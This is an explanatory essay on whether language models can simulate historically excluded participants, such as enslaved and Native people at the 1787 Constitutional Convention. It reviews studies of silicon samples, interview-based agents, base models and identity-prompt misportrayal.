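# Simulating historically excluded participants with language models in hypothetical deliberations

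## What it means to add excluded people to a past deliberation

Laws, constitutions and archives come mostly from people who held power in their own time. One proposed remedy is to have language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, speak for historically excluded participants, the people whom law or custom barred from making the rules or records of their time. The model plays them in a hypothetical deliberation, an imagined discussion used to learn what fair participants would have agreed to. The Philadelphia Convention of 1787, which drafted the United States Constitution, is a convenient case because so much is known about who attended.

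Every state except Rhode Island appointed delegates to the Constitutional Convention, 70 in all. According to the National Archives' *Meet the Framers of the Constitution*, 55 attended and 39 signed. All were white men. Ablavsky and Allread (2023), in *We the (Native) People?*, put the population at more than three million people of European descent, roughly 750,000 Black people (nearly 700,000 of them enslaved), and at least 150,000 Indigenous people, whose homelands made up about half the territory the new nation claimed. About one delegate attended for every 70,000 people. These figures don't count women separately, but if women made up half the white population, about 1.5 million white women were excluded, along with the Black and Native women in the other totals.

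Native nations still debated the Constitution. Before the Revolution, their dealings with the European empires had been governed by a body of practices and expectations that Ablavsky and Allread call the "diplomatic constitution". In the 1790s federal officials presented the new Constitution to Native leaders as a continuation of it. Native communities then deliberated among themselves and split over the new document's merits, as their white neighbours had. Most Native peoples rejected the Constitution and its political system, but the United States incorporated them by force. Some nations that had relied on the Constitution's promises later invoked it, unsuccessfully, against Removal, the forced deportations of the 1820s and 1830s.

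Past exclusion is an issue for AI because language models learn from the written record. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) lists laws, philosophical arguments, political debates and religious teachings among the texts they are trained on, and asks whether a model that has absorbed so many standpoints might judge impartially or would "reproduce the standpoint of dominant textual institutions". The question matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, because a system that learns values from laws and canons learns mostly from the people who could write them. For example, most of the people whom a 1787 statute treated as property left no text for a model to learn from, unlike the person who drafted it.

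### The procedure and its assumptions

A simulation of the missing debate would need six steps, and each takes something for granted.

1. Choose the norm in question. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Constitutional Convention of 1787* offers two candidates: the three-fifths compromise, which counted three-fifths of a state's enslaved people toward its seats in the House of Representatives, and a draft provision that stopped Congress from prohibiting the African slave trade. Picking one assumes that a rule makes sense apart from the bargain around it. It also fixes the agenda. Congress had called the Convention, in words that the archived page *The Founding Fathers* reproduces, "for the sole and express purpose of revising the Articles of Confederation", and the delegates wrote a new constitution instead. Simulated participants who may only discuss fractions have less freedom than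 the real delegates took.

2. List who was excluded. The list assumes that people fall into groups with a shared position. An enslaved woman belongs under two headings at least, and a white labourer without property may belong under another. Ablavsky and Allread warn that even a "Native" perspective on the Constitution never existed, because each nation had its own history with the document and its own views on it.

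3. Build a simulated participant for each group. Here the assumption is that the model holds enough evidence about these people to answer as they would have, and that one voice can stand for thousands. Researchers who build silicon samples, sets of model answers that stand in for a survey of living people, can at least run the real survey and compare. Nobody can poll the enslaved population of 1787.

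4. State fair rules of discussion. This presupposes an agreed idea of fairness, which philosophy does not supply. John Rawls proposed that people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, race or sex, and argued that they would protect equal liberties and allow economic inequality only where it benefits the worst off. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar device and got a different answer. As Neuman explains, a chooser who has an equal chance of being anyone, and who maximises expected welfare, ends up a utilitarian. A rule that enriched three million people and ruined 700,000 might pass Harsanyi's test. It would fail Rawls's.

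5. Run the discussion. Running it assumes that the simulated participants respond to one another's reasons. If one model writes every part, the slaveholder and the enslaved person in the debate are two outputs of the same system.

6. Read off a result. The result has to tell us something about the people, over and above the choice of model, the wording of the instructions and the luck of a single run.

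The seating plan in step 4 could change the outcome. If the organisers keep 55 seats and allot them by the population figures above, white Americans get about 42, enslaved people ten, Native people two and free Black people one. Half the white members would now be women, but white members voting as a bloc could still pass anything they wanted. Giving each group one seat would produce a different majority and quite possibly a different constitution. Most Native peoples also refused the arrangement altogether, so organisers who seat them as ordinary members have already decided the question they cared about most.

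Searches of preprint servers and the open web, repeated in October 2026, found no published study that runs the whole procedure. The closest match, *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026), simulates a constitutional convention with no historical people, in which language models draft a constitution for a community of AI agents. In each session, a single model played six or seven characters, including an Idealist, a Pragmatist, a Libertarian and, in some sessions, a would-be "Hegemon". Six families of models produced 40 constitutions with 627 clauses in total.

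Several of their findings bear on the steps above. The assemblies agreed on some basic provisions, such as due process and a ban on "digital slavery". Beyond these, the outcome depended heavily on the model, which is a problem for step 6. One model family, Z-AI, devoted half of its clauses to cognitive autonomy and expression, while GPT-OSS devoted 12 per cent. The assemblies produced no provisions about humans, who had no character in the debate, when the task prompt left them out. The characters also mostly recombined familiar legal ideas without working through what a new situation would change. If excluded people are to be admitted because they might have changed the terms of the debate, a system that recombines existing terms is a doubtful substitute for them.

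Two other works come close. In *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, Rountree and Gastil (2026) publish a sequence of prompts that covers much of the procedure, but for present-day policy questions. The model invents ten participants, checks whether it has missed any important group, and then has the participants discuss values, propose options and rank them. Rountree and Gastil want such simulations to support human judgment, not replace it. *Simulating U.S. Presidents for a Friendly Chat* (2026) deals with the past, but presidents are among the best-recorded people in American history.

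### How a model comes to speak as someone

Step 3 depends on how language models work. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns a stretch of text into a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next. In training, the model predicts each word of passages from a huge collection using the words before it, and a computer adjusts the parameters to make the actual next word slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text fluently. An opinion that fills thousands of pages shapes the parameters a great deal, while one that nobody wrote down can shape them only through what other people wrote about those who held it.

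Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen body of material. Developers use it to turn a model that continues text into an assistant. People write examples of good answers, others compare answers and mark the better one, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Neuman points out that this builds a political choice into the system, because somebody decides whose preferences count. Fine-tuning can also shape a model's manner, so a model may sound wise because its training rewarded restrained, institutional language that acknowledges all perspectives and recommends compromise. This is a serious defect in a debate about slavery, because when the simulated enslaved delegate proposes a reasonable middle way, the proposal may reflect the preferences of the people who rated chatbot answers.

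Prompting gives a model a written instruction without changing its parameters, and the effect lasts only while the instruction stays in the model's context. The easiest way to build a simulated participant is with an identity prompt, which tells the model to answer as a member of a named social group: "You are a free Black sailor in Philadelphia in 1787." But the model that produces the sailor's answers was also trained on text from the two centuries since. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, warn that models trained in the present may import present-day knowledge, assumptions and norms, even when they are carefully prompted or tuned. In principle a researcher can avoid this by training a model only on old texts, but the excluded people are missing from those texts.

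### Archival silence

Archival silence is the absence of people or events from surviving records because of how people made, kept and used those records. In the standard account, *Silencing the Past*, the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot (1995) distinguishes four moments at which silences enter history, and the Convention provides an example of each.

The making of sources comes first. The delegates met behind closed doors, and the fullest notes we have come from one of them, James Madison. They record what the people in the room said. Trouillot sees this as more than bad luck because "the production of traces is always also the creation of silences," meaning that writing down one speech leaves something else out.

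Then somebody has to keep the sources and let others see them, which Trouillot calls the making of archives. Madison's notes became widely available only in 1840, less than four years after his death (Amar 2025, *Born Equal*), so for half a century Americans argued about the Constitution without general access to its most detailed record.

Historians choose what to retrieve from archives, and their narratives can leave people out even when documents exist. Ablavsky and Allread observe that scholars know much about how people at the Founding talked about marginalised groups but little about what those groups said. They present evidence that Native peoples were discussing the Constitution all along, and they cite an earlier constitutional history in which Amar described American Indians as largely remaining "outside the conversational circle".

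The last moment is the making of history "in the final instance", when a society settles what an event meant. According to Ablavsky and Allread, lawyers who look for the Constitution's historical meaning have attended almost exclusively to its drafters and elite interpreters. Because U.S. courts give weight to original meaning, this narrow focus carries gaps in the historical record into the law.

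Trouillot treats the four moments as tools for analysis and says that they overlap in real time. Building a language model adds more such moments. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a study in which people conversed with a historically bounded model, describes how the biases of the record can compound as documents survive or perish, libraries digitise them, software converts the scans to text and developers select the training collection. It concludes that such a model extends what people wrote and preserved, and that nobody should treat it as a person sampled from the past.

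Trouillot also insists that "not all silences are equal" and that no single method redresses them all. In one chapter he recovers a forgotten colonel of the Haitian Revolution by rearranging evidence that was already available. In another, on why Western historians neglected the revolution itself, he says he has no new facts to offer. The silences around the people missing from Philadelphia also differ, and what a simulation could add depends on the kind of silence.

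Some excluded people left no words of their own. In *Paper Tracings in the Spectacularly Boisterous Archive of Slavery* (2025), her presidential address to the American Historical Association, Thavolia Glymph tells the story of William, an enslaved man or boy in South Carolina. He appears in his mother's will of 1831 and, as far as she has found, nowhere else. A model that spoke as William would draw on what other people wrote about other people. Some historians respond to such gaps with critical fabulation, openly imaginative narration built around archival fragments. Others leave the gap visible. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (Klein, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites Jessica Marie Johnson's use of the "null value", the database entry for missing information, to hold a place for people whose stories nobody can recover.

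In other cases, someone else recorded the words. William's mother, Lucy Buchanan, was a free Black woman whose will left her son to a white slaveholder's family. The will describes this as the "best disposition" for his welfare that South Carolina's laws allowed her. Her signature is a typeset X, and Glymph doubts whether she was present. Glymph still reads the document as testimony that Buchanan did what she thought best under laws that left her no good option, which is different from doing what she wanted. The words of many Native speakers also reach modern readers through translators and officials. A historian can ask what the law made it possible to say, but a model trained on such sentences learns their wording and may not distinguish a choice under duress from a preference.

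And some words survive while readers ignore them. Black men sent petition after petition to early state legislatures to demand an end to slavery, as an essay carried by Reader Supported News, *How We the People Lost Control of Our Lives*, recounts; eight men enslaved in Massachusetts were among the petitioners. Many Native leaders of the period spoke and wrote in English. These people do not need a simulated voice, because they have a real one, and the remedy is to read it. Glymph goes further and argues that scholars who keep declaring the enslaved silent add to the silencing. Her point has force against the whole proposal. Simulation looks most attractive for people like William, about whom the evidence is thinnest, and where the evidence is good it risks doing what Klein and colleagues warn against, replacing the real with the fabricated. (Whether anyone has the standing to speak for William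 is a further objection.)

### Two uses of a simulated participant

How much these gaps matter depends on what the simulation is for. Population simulation uses simulated people to estimate what a real group thinks or would decide, for instance whether most enslaved people would have preferred the three-fifths rule to no union. Argument surfacing uses simulated people only to raise arguments for humans to examine, without claiming how many real people would have held those views. A simulated delegate might object that the three-fifths rule gives slaveholders extra seats. Readers can weigh that objection on its merits and check whether any petitioner made it.

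The distinction follows *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), which cautions against population simulation because its agents did not reliably reproduce people's starting opinions or change their minds as a real deliberating public did. The paper treats argument surfacing as a more open possibility that still needs validation. The underlying idea predates language models. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008) argued in *Discursive Representation* that a democracy can represent discourses as well as persons or groups, and suggested a "Chamber of Discourses" to do this.

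Population simulations of the past are especially hard to validate. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that models reproduced several patterns in how people update their beliefs, but concludes that researchers must check each model and each hypothesis against human data. No such data exists or can be collected for most of the excluded people of 1787, so nobody can test an estimate of how they would have voted.

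Argument surfacing avoids that problem but has another. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) sharply distinguishes exploratory use of simulated people from methods with statistical guarantees, but it also warns of what Messeri and Crockett call an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which researchers believe they have seen the full range of possibilities when they have seen only a narrow part of it. A long list of objections to the three-fifths rule, for example, looks complete even when it isn't. A researcher could partly test for this using the Native debates of the 1790s, by asking a model for Native objections to the Constitution and counting how many of the recorded ones it misses. The researcher would first have to make sure that Ablavsky and Allread's work was not in the model's training data.

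## Simulated survey respondents built from profiles and interviews

Researchers have tested population simulation most thoroughly on living Americans, because they can compare the simulated answers with the real ones. Most of these tests use silicon samples, in which a language model receives a short profile of each person and answers a survey question as that person. A newer method replaces the profile with the transcript of a long interview.

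### Silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced the term "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and took profiles from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running series of academic surveys, and from a smaller survey of how Americans describe the two main parties. For each respondent, they filled in a first-person template with facts such as age, race, income and party, and GPT-3 continued the text. This gave them one simulated respondent for every real one.

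A profile changes the answer because a model's predictions depend on the text before them. In an example from Argyle and colleagues, "home" is a more likely continuation than "bananas" after "Can you come", but a less likely one after "Can you eat". Similarly, a statement that the speaker is a strong Republican makes some political words more probable and others less.

"Out of One, Many" defines algorithmic fidelity as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model match those in real groups of people. The paper argues that a model has many biases, not just one, and that a good profile selects the bias of the group it describes. It doesn't claim that the model can reproduce a particular individual.

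The people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of any country. Argyle and colleagues argue that a researcher can repair this by choosing the profiles, and the reasoning fits in one line:

P(view) = Σ P(view | profile) × P(profile)

P(profile) is the share of the population with a given profile. P(view | profile) is the share of people with that profile who hold the view. The Σ means adding up the products of these two shares for every profile. A model that answers without a profile relies on whatever mix of people its training text contains. A silicon sample replaces that mix with profiles from a nationally representative survey.

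Suppose a town has as many renters as homeowners, and 70 per cent of renters but only 20 per cent of owners support rent control, so true support is 45 per cent. If owners wrote four-fifths of the town's online comments, a model that mirrors the comments will estimate support at 30 per cent. Prompting it with equal numbers of renter and owner profiles raises the estimate to the correct 45 per cent.

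However, the repair only fixes P(profile). Argyle and colleagues note that it works only if the model already has P(view | profile) about right. If the model learned about renters mainly from what owners wrote about them, it might put renters' support at 40 per cent instead of 70. Even with the correct mix of profiles, the estimate of overall support would then be 30 per cent, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake.

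So the argument depends on showing that the model has learned each group's views. Argyle and colleagues propose four tests:

- Social Science Turing Test: people cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
- Backward continuity: someone who reads an answer can infer key parts of the profile behind it.
- Forward continuity: the answer follows naturally from the profile in form, tone and content.
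- Pattern correspondence: ideas, demographics and behaviour relate to one another in the simulated answers as they do in human data.

They set no pass mark. They ask instead for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups.

Their first study covered the Turing test and backward continuity. Human respondents and their simulated counterparts each listed four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats, and 2,873 people judged 7,675 of these lists without knowing which were which. They judged 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's lists to be human. GPT-3 did well, but the test was easy because a list of four words leaves little room for a revealing mistake.

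The second study in *Out of One, Many* used a harder test, in which the simulated respondents "voted" in three presidential elections. They gave the Republican candidate 39.1 per cent in 2012, against 40.4 per cent in the human survey, 43.2 against 47.7 in 2016, and 47.2 against 41.2 in 2020. These estimates are respectable, but the profiles included the respondent's party, which alone predicts most American votes. The fit was weak among independents, for whom that clue is missing. A third study found that survey answers were related to one another in similar ways in the simulated and human samples.

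Argyle and colleagues concluded that researchers studying US politics can use a silicon sample to explore hypotheses before they pay for a human survey.

### What the early critics found

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls to test which Americans' opinions a model's answers resemble. They compared several models with 60 demographic groups and found mismatches about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not remove the mismatch, so adding profiles may not fix the problem. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human feedback tended to give only the dominant view of certain groups, with an approval rating for Joe Biden above 99 per cent.

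Some of these mismatches may come from how researchers ask the questions. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's household questionnaire. The models tended to choose whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers shuffled the options, the models' answers became close to random, regardless of the models' size or training data.

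This creates a trap for anyone who measures which groups a model represents. Imagine a question with four options and a model that picks each one 25 per cent of the time. A group that splits 30, 25, 25 and 20 will look well represented. A group in which 85 per cent agree will look badly represented, even though the model has learned nothing about either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern throughout: the groups that models seemed to represent best were those whose own answers were most evenly spread. By this measure, a group united against slavery would look worse represented than a group that couldn't make up its mind. (GPT-3 completed sentences in *Out of One, Many* and did not choose lettered options, so the finding doesn't directly overturn those results.)

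Simulated respondents can also get the average right but the spread of answers wrong. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT take on different profiles and rate 11 social and political groups on a scale from cold to warm. Its average ratings were close to those in the ANES, but they varied less from person to person. The results also shifted with small changes of wording, and the same prompt gave different results three months later. Underwood and colleagues, summarising this work, point to its finding that simulated samples under-represent minority opinions in particular. That error might be tolerable in an opinion poll, but in a deliberation it removes the dissenters whose views the exercise is meant to bring out.

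In *Machine Bias*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) found that models' answers had a strong bias and low variance on each topic, but the direction of the bias changed from one topic to the next with no apparent pattern. They call this "machine bias". Most critics instead expect a model to lean consistently towards some social group, such as educated liberals. A researcher can offset a consistent lean by adding profiles of other people, but if Boelaert and colleagues are right, choosing better profiles can't correct machine bias because its direction is unpredictable. GPT-3's election results fit this concern, as they understated the Republican vote twice and then overstated it.

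### Interviews in place of profiles

These critics tested models that have since been superseded, and a profile gives any model very little information about a person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) supplied far more in a study first posted as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. In 2026 they revised the study using a current model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and retitled it *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*.

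The researchers recruited 1,052 US adults, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewer interviewed each of them by voice for about two hours, following the script of an existing interview study, the American Voices Project, and making up follow-up questions. The script starts with the person's life story and goes on to subjects such as arrests among family and friends. Transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The participants then completed the General Social Survey (GSS), a standard survey of American attitudes, along with a personality questionnaire, five economic games for real money and five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

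Each simulated person is a generative agent, a language model with a persona and a memory that answers and acts as one person. For each question, the researchers put the participant's whole interview transcript into the prompt and told the model to imitate the participant. They did not give the model the participant's answer to that question, and they dropped 27 GSS questions that were too similar to something in the interview.

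Park and colleagues identify two ways the model uses the transcript. It can find the answer there, perhaps in a reply about something else, or infer it. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that she probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. The interviews contain the answer to about one GSS question in ten and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten.

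People do not answer surveys consistently, so the 2024 version divided each agent's accuracy by the participant's own consistency over two weeks, a score called normalised accuracy. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers and the agents match 68 per cent, the score is 68 ÷ 80 = 0.85. The study's main result was also 0.85, which means that the agents matched participants' answers 85 per cent as often as participants repeated them, not that 85 per cent of the agents' answers were correct.

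The revised study reports raw accuracy for each method. The last column below divides it by the participants' own consistency of 79.5 per cent.

| Method | GSS answers matched | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 |
| Sample's most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 0.75 |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
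| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

Giving everyone the most common answer, regardless of their differences, already scores 0.75. A demographic profile adds about one point of raw accuracy. The profile method does have the advantage of working without the real survey, which a researcher needs to find the most common answers. But profiles should capture how people differ, and they barely do. The profile-based agents matched the real person's answers 61 per cent of the time and those of a simulation with no information about the person 75 per cent of the time.

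Interviews help much more. They close about half of the gap between giving everyone the most common answer and predicting people's answers as well as people reproduce their own. Adding survey answers closes about two-thirds. The content of the interviews seems to matter more than the participants' way of speaking, because bullet-point summaries did nearly as well as the full transcripts (68.7 per cent). Older methods are still competitive. A conventional statistical model that used demographics and other survey answers, and learned from other participants' replies to the same question, reached 72.6 per cent.

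Accuracy can also differ between groups. Park and colleagues measured this as the difference between the best-predicted group and the worst-predicted. In 2024 they reported that interviews narrowed the gaps for both race and political ideology. The revised analysis doesn't support this for interviews alone:

- For ideology, the gap was 7.9 percentage points with a demographic profile and 6.9 with an interview, a difference that chance could explain. With survey answers it fell to 4.5, and with both sources to 5.2, the same as the gap in how consistently the groups repeated their own answers.
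- For race, interviews doubled the gap, from 1.8 points to 3.6. None of the other methods changed it significantly.

The 3.6-point gap is small, but it doesn't support the common expectation that a life story would help most where stereotypes do the most damage. The sample also missed some of the people whom models are most likely to represent poorly. Only 2.3 per cent of participants lacked a high-school degree, against a target of 10.6 per cent, and everyone took part in English.

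Simulating a population takes more than simulating individuals accurately, and on this point current evidence largely confirms the early critics. Given demographic profiles, Opus 5.5 produced answers with 70 per cent of the spread in the participants' real answers. The simulated people's attitudes also matched their left-right position much too closely, with an average correlation of 0.57, against 0.26 among the participants. Using interviews and surveys together raised the spread to 87 per cent and lowered the correlation to 0.38. It reduced seven of the eight distortions measured but eliminated none. A simulated convention built this way would have fewer people who break with their own side than a real one, and compromises often depend on such people.

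The exception was the economic games, in which people decide how to divide money, whether to trust a stranger or whether to contribute to a common pot. Simulated players stayed closer than real ones to the choices that earn the most money, and richer information about them made no difference. None of the prompted agents predicted an individual's choices better than the average choice did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people describe themselves but not how they act when something is at stake. That difference would matter in a simulated constitutional bargain, where the participants have a great deal to lose.

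The agents also exaggerated the experimental effects, by a median factor of 8.2 for profile-based agents and 4.9 for agents with interviews and surveys. In one experiment, the profile-based agents showed a significant effect but the human participants did not. The agents were still good at distinguishing large effects from small ones (the correlation was 0.92 for agents with both interviews and surveys, though over only five experiments). This supports using simulations to find which questions are worth asking, but the exaggeration is a reason not to rely on them for the answers.

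Three members of the team co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, after designing the study and collecting the data. The team nonetheless cautions that its findings do not establish that simulated answers can or should replace human ones. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026), at the Pew Research Center, reach a similar conclusion in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers? Not Really*.

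### The case for untuned models

Some researchers think many of these studies used the wrong kind of model. In *User Simulation via Language Models*, a doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, Kang (2026) argues that people are better simulated by base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been fine-tuned into assistants. Base models learn a "mixture of voices" from the text of hundreds of millions of writers. Fine-tuning suppresses much of that variety because it rewards clear and helpful answers, and real people are often neither clear nor helpful. Kang attributes much of the reported failure of simulation to telling an assistant to play a role.

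The alternative also starts with a life story, but a model writes it. The method, called Anthology, has three steps:

1. A base model responds many times to an open request such as "Tell me about yourself", and each response becomes the backstory of an imaginary person.
2. The researcher estimates how likely it is that the person in each backstory has particular traits, such as a given age, income or party. For a real survey respondent with traits t₁ to tₖ, the match with a backstory is the product of these probabilities: P(t₁) × P(t₂) × … × P(tₖ). If a backstory has a 0.9 chance of belonging to a woman and a 0.5 chance of belonging to someone over 65, its match with a woman over 65 is 0.45.
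3. An algorithm pairs each real respondent with a backstory so that the matches are as good as possible, and the model answers the survey as a continuation of that backstory.

Kang found that the results matched the distribution of opinion in Pew surveys more closely than those of existing persona methods, including for under-represented groups. Longer backstories written as interviews also reproduced some less obvious findings, such as the way partisans exaggerate what the other side thinks of them. Kang treats this as a sign that the model answers as a member of a group would, and not as an outsider imitating one, a problem called misportrayal. In further work the method reproduced people's favouritism towards their own party in experiments spanning more than a decade, though that period is still very recent.

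Other work gives the argument some support. In *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) recommend reducing the influence of instruction-tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions, because models can be too agreeable. They also suggest asking a model to predict a person's answer as an expert would, instead of playing the person. They defend the whole field because most studies have tried only a few of the available improvements. In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuned and untuned versions of six open models to show how much the choice between them matters. Several of them also worked on *Out of One, Many*.

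But variety alone doesn't make a simulation accurate, since a model that answered at random would also produce varied answers. Park and colleagues found that agents built from a self-written paragraph had the weakest links between attitudes, and so looked the least stereotyped by that measure. This was a side effect of noise, since those agents were also the least accurate about individuals. Newer models don't always do better, either. The older GPT-4o, given only demographic profiles, lost little of the real spread of answers, while Opus 5.5 lost 30 per cent.

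In the same study, fine-tuning a model on human answers worked better than prompting. The team fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' interviews, surveys and answers, then tested it on the other participants. It reached 75.2 per cent accuracy on the GSS and removed more of the distortions than Opus 5.5 did. Accuracy was only 62.2 per cent when the same procedure used demographics alone, so the best results still required detailed information about each person.

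Another possible remedy is to simulate people with a mix of models instead of just one. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) reports a test of this on a much simpler task, listing words that begin with a given letter, with 34 models in 45 configurations. Many produced a plausible number of words on average, but no single model or combination of models matched the full range of differences between people. These models are no longer current, and the task didn't involve opinions, but the result is discouraging for a method that is supposed to supply missing points of view.

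### What fails for the dead

A researcher simulating the people excluded from the Philadelphia convention could still estimate the P(profile) half of the formula, because rough population figures for 1787 exist. The researcher could write profiles in the right proportions, such as an enslaved field hand in Virginia, a free Black sailor in Philadelphia and a farmer's widow in Connecticut. A model would answer for each of them, and the output would look exactly like a silicon sample.

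The method fails at estimating P(view | profile). Argyle and colleagues insist that researchers first check a model's fidelity for the topic and groups in question. They could do this for American voters, whom political scientists have surveyed for decades, but nobody surveyed enslaved field hands. Accuracy for living voters doesn't guarantee accuracy for enslaved people, because models have learned from an enormous amount of text by living voters. Anthis and colleagues list inaccuracy in unfamiliar contexts as one of the field's challenges, and 1787 is among the least familiar periods of American politics for a model trained mostly on recent text.

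Interviews are impossible, so the nearest substitute is a text that the person left, such as the petition from eight men enslaved in Massachusetts. Park and colleagues found that agents kept most of their advantage when the researchers randomly deleted 80 per cent of each transcript (67.1 per cent accuracy, against 69.4 with full transcripts), but this does not show that a few pages of any text are enough. A random fifth of a two-hour conversation still touches on family, work, money, religion and politics, whereas a petition covers one subject, and its writers had to persuade legislators who held power over them.

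The model would also have to infer more. It can safely infer that a full-time student in America today has no supervisor at work. To make similar guesses about the life of an enslaved man in the eighteenth century, it has to rely on what other people wrote about lives like his, much of it long afterwards. Normalised accuracy can't measure how good those guesses are, because it requires asking the person being simulated the same questions twice, which is impossible when that person is dead.

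The safeguards, too, are designed for living people. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Park believes people should own and control the agents that portray them, as they should their genomic data. His team keeps a log so that participants can see what their agents are doing.

That leaves only the bare profile for simulating the enslaved people of 1787. Simulations of living Americans built from bare profiles did about as well as giving everyone the sample's most common answer, and nobody knows what the most common answer was among the enslaved people of 1787.

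## How identity prompts misportray, flatten and caricature groups

A simulated participant in a deliberation has to speak, not just choose an option as in a survey. A model that picks plausible options for a group may still speak in a way that the group's members would not recognise. A bare profile of an enslaved woman in 1787 is an identity prompt, so the nearest evidence on how a model would speak as her comes from studies that gave models identity prompts for living groups and examined what the models wrote.

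Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, identify three problems with identity prompts. Misportrayal means the model's answers resemble outsiders' imitations of a group more than the group's own answers. Flattening means simulated members of a group differ from one another less than real members do. Essentialising means treating an identity as a fixed trait that explains how a person thinks.

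### Insiders, outsiders and models

The experiment covered 16 identities in the United States, based on race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. For each identity, 100 members of the group answered as themselves and 100 people outside it answered as they imagined a member would, for a total of 3,200 participants. Four models from 2023 answered the same questions 100 times per identity when told to speak from the perspective of, for example, "a Black woman living in America". The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, whose developer had removed moralising answers from its tuning data.

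People and models wrote free text in response to three kinds of question:

- what it is like to hold the identity in American society today
- political opinions on topics where the groups were likely to disagree, such as immigration or gun regulation
- annotation tasks, in which they judged whether messages were toxic or rewrote complaints in a positive way

Free text is hard to compare, so Wang and colleagues measured similarity in six ways. Two measures use the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of distinct words and word pairs in two texts that appear in both. Counting single words, "I feel safe here" and "I feel tired here" share three of five words, so the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Another two use Sentence-BERT, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For both methods, the researchers calculated a model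 answer's average distance from all the human answers and its distance from the closest one. For the last two measures, they put each answer on a five-point scale, such as how difficult it makes life seem, and compared either the averages or the whole distributions.

Each measure gives one distance from the model's answers to the insiders' and another to the outsiders'. If the outsiders' answers are significantly closer, the comparison counts as misportrayal. The researchers first deleted phrases that named the identity, so the words "as a woman" could not decide the result. Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons per question. These are the results for the three identities that the models misportrayed most consistently on the first kind of question:

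| Identity in the prompt | What it is like to hold the identity | Political opinions (two questions) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On political opinions, models also misportrayed members of Generation Z in 27 of 48 comparisons and women in 26. If models were equally close to insiders and outsiders, about one comparison in 40 would favour the outsiders by chance. Both counts are well above that, but they overstate the evidence because the six measures all score the same answers.

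When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a visually impaired person's views on immigration, one answer began with "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person who imagines being blind may think of blindness first, but someone who has been blind for decades may have an opinion about immigration that has nothing to do with their sight.

The annotation tasks showed no misportrayal, because identity made little difference to how either people or models answered them. Wang and colleagues conclude that identity prompts may do relatively little harm in some annotation work, such as labelling a dataset that would be too expensive to label by hand.

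Two details in the study's appendices qualify the main result. In many cases the insiders' and outsiders' answers did not differ significantly, so a model could be closer to the outsiders by only a small margin. The differences were clearest for Black people and Black women. Some participants also seem to have used a chatbot to write their answers. One researcher read eight sets of 100 answers and suspected chatbot use in eight answers from people imitating women and none from women, and in six from people imitating non-binary people and two from non-binary people. The team had no reliable way to remove these answers. They would make the outsiders look slightly more like a model than they are, though there are too few to explain the whole pattern.

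### Text rarely says who wrote it

Wang and colleagues trace misportrayal to the training data. Most text online does not state its author's race, gender or disability. A woman who reviews a restaurant seldom mentions that she is a woman, so the model does not learn from her review to associate her way of writing with the word "woman". When a text does name an identity, the author may well be describing somebody else. A prompt that names an identity therefore leads the model to draw on text about the group, much of it written by outsiders.

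This would explain the otherwise surprising result for White people. They have written a very large share of the text in English, but they rarely mention being White, which many of them regard as the norm. People of other races may be more likely to mention that someone is White. The outcome is the same for non-binary people and people with impaired vision, but in their case it is because other people often discuss them. On this account, the result depends on who uses the group's name in writing, and even a powerful group may rarely use its own name.

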